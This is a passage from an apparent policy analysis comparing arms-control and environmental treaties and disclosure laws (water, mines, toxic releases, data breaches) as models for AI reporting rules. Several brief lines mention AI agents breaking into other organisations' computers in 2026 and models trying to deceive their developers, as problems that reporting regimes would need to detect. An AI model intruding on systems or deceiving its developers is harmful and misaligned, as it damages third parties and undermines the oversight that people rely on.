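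The declarations did not expose the worst violation, an enormous secret weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran throughout this period. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have made declarations compulsory and allowed visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch a country determined to cheat, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, and that visits could expose defence research and companies' trade secrets. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

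### Changed facts or changed interests

| Problem | What governments agreed first | What they tried to add | Time between them | What best explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid rain | Data exchange and shared monitoring, 1979 | A 30% sulphur cut, 1985; national ceilings, 1994 | Under 6 years; nearly 15 years | Damage to German forests, cheaper ways to cut sulphur, and shared data for the later targets |
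| Ozone | Research and reporting, 1985 | A 50% cut in CFCs, 1987, then a phase-out | 2½ years | The ozone hole, substitutes, and penalties for staying out |
| Climate | Emission inventories, 1992 | Binding targets, 1997; targets that countries choose themselves, 2015 | 5½ years; 23 years | High costs and disputes over who should bear them |
| Armies in Europe | Notice of large manoeuvres, 1975 | Inspections, 1986; limits on weapons, 1990 | 11 years; 15 years | Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race |
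| Biological weapons | A ban without inspections, 1972; declarations, 1986 | Compulsory declarations and visits, rejected in 2001 | 15 years after the declarations | Secrecy, and doubts that inspections would work |

One explanation for the successes is that reporting built trust and a common set of facts, which made limits possible. A rival explanation is that governments' interests changed, so they accepted both better reports and stricter limits.

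Climate change is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that reporting leads to limits. Governments have had good data and regular meetings for decades, but the binding targets did not last. Similarly, Britain and West Germany both received EMEP's results under the acid rain treaty, but West Germany changed its policy when its forests seemed to be dying, and Britain changed its policy when it could burn less coal.

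The trust explanation fits the biological weapons talks less well than the poor reporting and lack of inspections suggest. Fuller declarations would not have removed the American objections, which concerned secrets and the difficulty of detecting cheats. The talks on European armies favour the rival explanation even more strongly, because accurate figures came after the Soviet leadership decided it wanted a deal.

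Still, a government's view of its interests depends on what it knows. Germany would not have cut sulphur to save its forests if nobody had linked the damage to air pollution. (The forests did not die off as many Germans had feared, so the link did not have to be fully accurate to change policy.) Governments and companies were most persuaded by evidence that they were harming themselves. Evidence of dead fish in Norway had influenced the German government much less.

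Reporting also seems to have saved time once interests had changed. When West Germany began to support cuts, the countries already had a treaty, a secretariat and a monitoring network that both blocs accepted, and they agreed on cuts within about three years. They might have agreed nearly as fast without these, since EMEP had little influence on the 30% figure, but they could not have set the 1994 targets without them.

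These histories provide less evidence than the number of treaties suggests. The air pollution treaty and the military notices both grew out of the Helsinki conference and benefited when the Cold War eased, so they are not independent cases. People also remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and write less about framework agreements that never led to anything.

### Which conditions hold for AI

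A few companies dominate frontier AI, as a few dominated CFC production. Limits that bound all of them would cover most of the problem, at least until weaker developers caught up. Some of these companies also have a reason to want common rules. OpenAI asked California for a tougher law after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, much as American chemical firms preferred a treaty to national rules that left their competitors alone.

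But an AI company that gave up training a dangerous model would not have a safer product ready to sell at five times the price, as DuPont did with its CFC substitutes. Better methods for controlling AI could change this if customers would pay for them and rivals could not easily copy them. For now, a limit on training would mostly cost the leading companies money.

Military rivalry between the United States and China is a greater obstacle. No government thought it would lose a war by giving up CFCs. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a closer parallel, but it came only when the Soviet Union no longer wanted to compete, whereas the United States and China both still want to lead in AI. Their channel for notifying each other of incidents resembles the advance notices of military exercises agreed at Helsinki in 1975, but it has no published threshold for when a notice is due.

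Evidence of harm at home could matter more than trust between the two countries. West Germany did not need to believe Soviet promises to protect its own forests, and Sheehan similarly expects each country to improve AI safety for its own sake. The break-ins of 2026 gave American officials some evidence of this kind, but the damage was limited, and a government can respond to such incidents by improving security at its own companies without accepting any limit on how capable their models become.

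Trade measures would work on some countries but probably not on China, the most important one. The United States and its allies control much of the supply of advanced chips and could reserve them for countries that accept common rules. That would give a small state that wanted to build data centres a strong reason to agree. China already faces export controls and is developing its own chips, so the threat of losing access has less force. The United States has also kept the controls out of the talks.

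AI also lacks anything like EMEP. Countries can measure the sulphur that reaches them from abroad with their own instruments, whatever the polluter reports, but they cannot measure from outside a data centre whether a model has tried to deceive its developer. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons, where the work takes place indoors, the equipment has innocent uses and companies have secrets to protect. American and Chinese institutes might start by each running a common set of tests on their own country's models. This would show whether the two sides were worried about the same behaviour, but each would have to trust the other's results.

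The Montreal Protocol combines regular expert reviews with binding votes. Governments that are not ready to limit AI could still agree fairly easily on when experts would review the evidence and how members would decide what to do about it. Binding votes would be harder to agree on, because neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on AI.

The compromise over Soviet sulphur let officials keep their factories secret, because what mattered to the neighbours was the pollution that crossed the border. China and the United States could make a similar compromise on AI. Each could report how often its companies' models had entered computers in the other country, and how serious the intrusions were, without naming the company or describing the model. These reports would be harder to check, though, because the Soviet Union's neighbours had their own measurements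 to compare with its figures, while the victim of an AI intrusion can check only the intrusions it has noticed.

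## Statistical studies of disclosure laws and treaties

Histories of treaties over-represent successes. Suppose 100 agreements begin with reporting and 20 later gain binding limits. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and only 8 of the other 80, about 65% of the histories will describe a success, although only 20% of the agreements succeeded.

Statistical studies reduce this bias by including the failures, and the best compare organisations that had to disclose information with similar ones that did not. They give fairly good evidence that disclosure laws can improve conduct. For instance, American water suppliers violated health standards about a third less often once they had to publish their violations. There is much less evidence that disclosure leads to stricter rules.

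### Water suppliers and their customers

In 1996 Congress required community water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. The first reports came out in 1999 and covered 1998. Suppliers with up to 500 customers only have to provide the report on request. Larger ones must publish it, for example in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers must mail it, and those with at least 100,000 must also put it online.

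Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality* summarizes their 2008 study of Massachusetts, which compared water suppliers that had to mail their reports with smaller ones that did not. The large suppliers had been breaking the rules about once every two years. Mailing reduced their total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with 46,900 suppliers across the country from 1990 to 2001. They matched each supplier that had to publish with a smaller one that did not, in the same region, with the same kind of ownership and water source and a similar record. After the law took effect, yearly health violations per supplier fell by 0.023 among those that had to publish and rose by about 0.016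 among the others. The difference of 0.039 is a third of the publishing suppliers' average of 0.119, or roughly one fewer violation a year for every 26 suppliers.

About two-fifths of that difference comes from the small suppliers getting worse, so the estimate assumes that the larger ones would have gotten worse too without the law. The researchers tested this by repeating the analysis as if the law had started in 1994, 1995, 1996 or 1997, and found no effect in any of those years, which is reassuring. But when they left out the 4,147 suppliers with more than 10,000 customers, the effect disappeared in one of the two versions of the analysis, so those suppliers may account for much of the improvement.

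Publishing seemed to matter more than the method of delivery, since the results for mailing and online posting were mixed. The improvement lasted for all four years the researchers could observe.

The reason suppliers improved is less clear. Customers could hardly switch, because nearly every supplier has a local monopoly. Bennear and Olmstead first thought political pressure was the most likely reason. They doubted that suppliers learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to tell the state about violations. In the later study, with Baker, they instead favoured learning and better procedures, partly because suppliers responded in much the same way whatever their customers' income, race or politics.

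For AI, this affects how much developers should have to publish. If companies improve because their own managers pay more attention, confidential reports could work nearly as well as public ones. Participants in the G7's AI reporting framework described a similar benefit. A confidential report to a state emergency office will do much less if companies improve because they fear embarrassment.

Water suppliers can also avoid violations by taking extra samples, without making the water any cleaner. Suppose a rule allows bacteria in at most 5% of a month's samples, and a supplier finds them in 3 samples out of 50, or 6%. If it takes ten more samples and all are clean, it has 3 out of 60, exactly 5%, and no violation to report. *Sampling out*, a study of more than 500 Massachusetts water systems, found that suppliers took extra samples strategically and so avoided a significant number of violations.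 Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally, because they would have needed paper records from every supplier.

The national figures have gaps too. Federal auditors estimated in 2011 that states correctly passed on 76% of health violations to the federal government, but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard, found that the scope, quality and use of the annual reports had improved little over the years.

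### Mine safety in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform, required companies listed with the US securities regulator to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The mine safety regulator already published this information on its website. In *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) could therefore study what happened when the same information also reached readers of financial reports. They compared the listed companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports.

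According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, Dodd-Frank's new disclosure requirement reduced safety citations at mines by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the companies gave up some output to make real changes. Mine operators report injuries themselves and could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations, which also fell.

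Investors seem to have been the main reason. When an inspector finds an imminent danger, a listed company has to file a special notice. The typical share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in such a notice as well as on the regulator's website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when an imminent danger order appeared in both places as when it appeared only on the website.

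A frontier developer's safety report may similarly have little effect if it is posted on a web page that few investors read. Even excellent summaries of AI incidents published by California could draw less response than if publicly traded developers had to describe the same incidents to their shareholders.

### Toxic chemicals and stolen data

The water and mining laws required companies to disclose violations of existing rules, so Bennear and Olmstead describe disclosure as a complement to regulation. Most AI reporting laws have no such rules to complement, which makes the Toxics Release Inventory a closer comparison. Congress created the inventory in 1986 after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories above a certain size have to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the inventory does not limit the amount.

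James Hamilton found in 1995 that when the first figures came out in 1989, the share prices of the companies they covered fell by an average of 0.3%, or $4.1 million in market value. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later reduced their emissions most. Investors may have pushed them to do so, but a company with an unusually bad first year would probably have reported a lower figure the next year anyway.

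The companies also calculate their own figures, often from estimates, so they can lower the figures by changing the method. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared reported air emissions with readings from government monitors and found that the readings did not always match large reported cuts. The inventory may well have reduced pollution, but probably by less than the reported totals suggest.

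Laws on data breaches require companies to tell people when somebody may have stolen their personal information. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, studied the effect of these laws using identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Researchers cannot judge the laws by counting breaches, because a notification law makes more breaches public even if fewer occur. Forty-five states had such a law in force by the end of 2009, and the laws had started at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in complaints in states that had just gained a law with changes in states that did not yet have one.

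One study of state data breach notification laws found that they reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an earlier version of the study, which used data up to 2007, had found a reduction of only 2%. A small effect is plausible, since the thief already has the data by the time a notice arrives. Any effect is also hard to measure, because many victims never learn how their information was stolen. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled".

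### What the more effective laws have in common

Romanosky and colleagues also describe Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie's (2003) study of restaurants. When restaurants had to disclose their hygiene grades, their inspection scores rose and fewer people fell ill from food. Health inspectors graded every restaurant on the same scale, and diners could easily go elsewhere.

| Disclosure | Who can act on it | Can readers compare the results? | Who checks them? | Effect |
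|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant hygiene | Diners | Yes, on one scale | Health inspectors | Higher scores and less illness |
| Mine safety | Investors | Yes | Inspectors issue the citations | 11% fewer citations, 13% fewer injuries |
| Drinking water | Customers, but they can rarely switch supplier | Yes, against federal standards | Mostly the suppliers, with some state oversight | About 33% fewer health violations |
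| Toxic releases | Investors and neighbours | Roughly, by chemical and quantity | Mostly the companies | Larger reported cuts where share prices fell most |
| Data breaches | People whose data somebody stole | Hardly | Mostly the companies | About 6% less identity theft from breaches |

Disclosure seems to work best when readers can act on a bad result, compare it with others, and trust that someone outside the company has checked it. Five laws are far too few to prove this, and the percentages measure different things. The drinking water law also doesn't fit the pattern well, because customers had almost no power and the effect was still large. Federal standards may have made up for this by making violations easy to recognise.

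Broader evidence from corporate reporting is consistent with the mining study. *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure around the World* (Krueger, Sautner and colleagues, 2021) compared countries' rules on environmental, social and governance reporting. After disclosure became compulsory, harmful incidents involving companies became less likely, and the companies with the worst records improved their reporting most.

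Current AI disclosures are weak by these standards. Large business customers and investors could act on them, but the disclosures are hard to compare or check, even with outside rankings such as the AI Safety Index. A common set of tests run by an independent laboratory would probably change how AI companies behave more than longer safety frameworks would.

### From breach notices to security rules

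California passed the first state breach notification law in 2002. Joe Simitian, one of the legislators who introduced it, later said that a spelling error, a news story and an unrelated concern with digital signatures had helped it pass. The law covered California residents wherever the company was based.

In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. California was then the only state that required such a notice. After officials in other states demanded to know about their own residents, the company notified about 110,000 more people. Eight more states had notification laws in force by the end of that year, and another 19 followed in 2006. Every state had one by about 2022.

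This is a good example of a required disclosure leading to more legislation, since the public might never have heard about ChoicePoint without California's law. But the other states mostly adopted the same measure, so the number of states with such a law grew much more than what the laws required. The same has been true so far of California's AI law.

Romanosky and colleagues checked whether states with more identity theft adopted disclosure laws sooner, and found no sign of it. The states therefore don't seem to have acted because they had measured the problem and found it serious. Romanosky and colleagues cite the political scientist Jack Walker, who argued in 1969 that once enough states have a programme, it gains its own momentum and legislators elsewhere find it hard to resist. New York and Illinois may have copied California's AI law for similar reasons.

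The copied laws also differed in ways that may affect how well they work. At least 25 states required a notice when an outsider had probably obtained the data, while others required one only if harm was likely. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research that groups the laws by these thresholds, by who can enforce them, and by whether regulators also receive the notice.

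Some stricter rules did follow. In 2006 ChoicePoint settled with the Federal Trade Commission, paying $15 million and agreeing to an independent security audit every two years until 2026. No other case under these laws comes as close to showing that a required disclosure led to compulsory audits, although the audits applied to only one company and the commission used powers it already had. A 2004 California law required businesses to take reasonable security measures. Massachusetts set more detailed rules in 2010, including encryption of personal data on laptops, and New York added general security duties in 2019.

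It is hard to say how much the notices contributed to these laws. California enacted its security law before the ChoicePoint scandal, and Massachusetts authorised its security rules in the same 2007 statute that introduced notification. Security rules often came after notification laws, but in health care the federal government issued security rules in 2003 and required breach notices only in 2009, which shows that legislators did not need to start with notices.

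At the federal level, attacks on important companies had more influence than notices to consumers. In May 2021 criminals forced the shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel. Later that month the government ordered pipeline operators to report attacks, and in July it ordered them to adopt specific defences. Officials could not have learned much from the reports in less than two months, and the same attack explains both orders.

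Congress took a milder approach in 2022, when it passed a law that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents but does not set security standards for them. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes this as a move from voluntary to mandatory reporting, prompted by the Colonial Pipeline attack and an earlier attack through SolarWinds software. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

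The duty still has not taken effect, because it needs a detailed rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version. In February 2026 it asked for further comments, according to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still awaiting approval on 10 November. Many companies had asked for a narrower scope and less paperwork. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

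More than four and a half years after Congress agreed on a reporting duty, no company had been required to file a report under it. AI reporting may not be as quick as its advocates often assume if Congress leaves the definition of an incident to an agency.

Officials sometimes introduce reporting and security requirements together. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes planned rules that would require government contractors to report breaches within 72 hours and meet strict security standards. The government can insist on both because the contractors want its business. It could do the same with AI developers that sell to federal agencies.

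### Whether deeper treaties have fewer members

Barrett and Downs both suspected that the more a treaty requires of its members, the fewer countries join it. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) argued that this is too simple, because a treaty can be deep in several ways. They looked separately at how specific a treaty's obligations are, whether it provides for monitoring and enforcement, how it settles disputes, and whether it offers members help.

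Bernauer and colleagues found that only specific obligations reduced participation in the global environmental treaties they studied. Monitoring and enforcement provisions did not deter countries, dispute settlement provisions tended to attract them, and assistance attracted substantially more. The researchers concluded that governments don't always have to weaken a treaty to gain members.

Spilker and Koubi, who worked on that study, reached a less encouraging result when they examined whether 162 countries ratified 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties. The definition of a hard treaty combines several features, including procedures for resolving disputes, so it may hide differences between those features. Countries were also less likely to ratify a treaty if their legislature had to approve it by more than a simple majority.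 The US Senate needs a two-thirds majority to approve a treaty, which would be a serious obstacle to any binding treaty on AI.

If Bernauer and colleagues are right, an AI agreement could include inspections without losing many members, as long as it did not set precise limits on training. That would be a reason to require more than reporting from the start. But governments probably write strong monitoring into a treaty when they already expect their partners to accept it, which would make monitoring seem to deter fewer countries from joining than it does. These studies also give every country equal weight, whereas an AI treaty with 150 members would achieve little if the United States and China stayed out.

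The most relevant number for the step-by-step strategy would be the share of framework conventions that later gain binding protocols. Even a high share would not prove that frameworks help, because governments might have chosen them when they already expected to agree on limits later. A fairer test would compare problems that led to a framework convention with similar problems that did not, but failed negotiations are much harder to find and count.

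### Why legislation is harder to study than conduct

Baker and colleagues studied 46,900 water suppliers, which Congress had divided by size for reasons largely unrelated to water quality. A researcher studying whether disclosure laws lead to stricter laws has at most fifty states to compare. States also copy one another, and their legislators choose whether to pass these laws. Legislators who adopt a reporting law early may simply favor regulation more than those in other states, and would then probably have adopted stricter rules early anyway.

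The toxics inventory shows how hard it is to tell whether disclosure leads to limits. In 1990, a year after the first figures came out, Congress ordered limits on 189 toxic air pollutants. The figures probably helped supporters by giving them a national total. But federal regulators had limited only seven such pollutants in the previous twenty years, and members of Congress were already frustrated with the delay. The whole country received the inventory at once, so there is no similar place without it for comparison.

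If publishing violations makes companies behave better, legislators have less reason to pass a stricter law. A researcher who counted only laws would then record no effect from disclosure, and might attribute the lack of a stricter law to complacency rather than better conduct. Measuring both laws and conduct would help, but AI has no agreed equivalent of a water violation to count.

Breach notification laws perhaps offer the best test of whether disclosure leads to stronger regulation, because states adopted them over several years. Researchers could check whether a state became more likely to pass a security law after companies had sent its residents many breach notices, controlling for how strictly the state regulated other industries. The three state laws on frontier AI provide far less data, and Congress may override them before anyone can compare their results.
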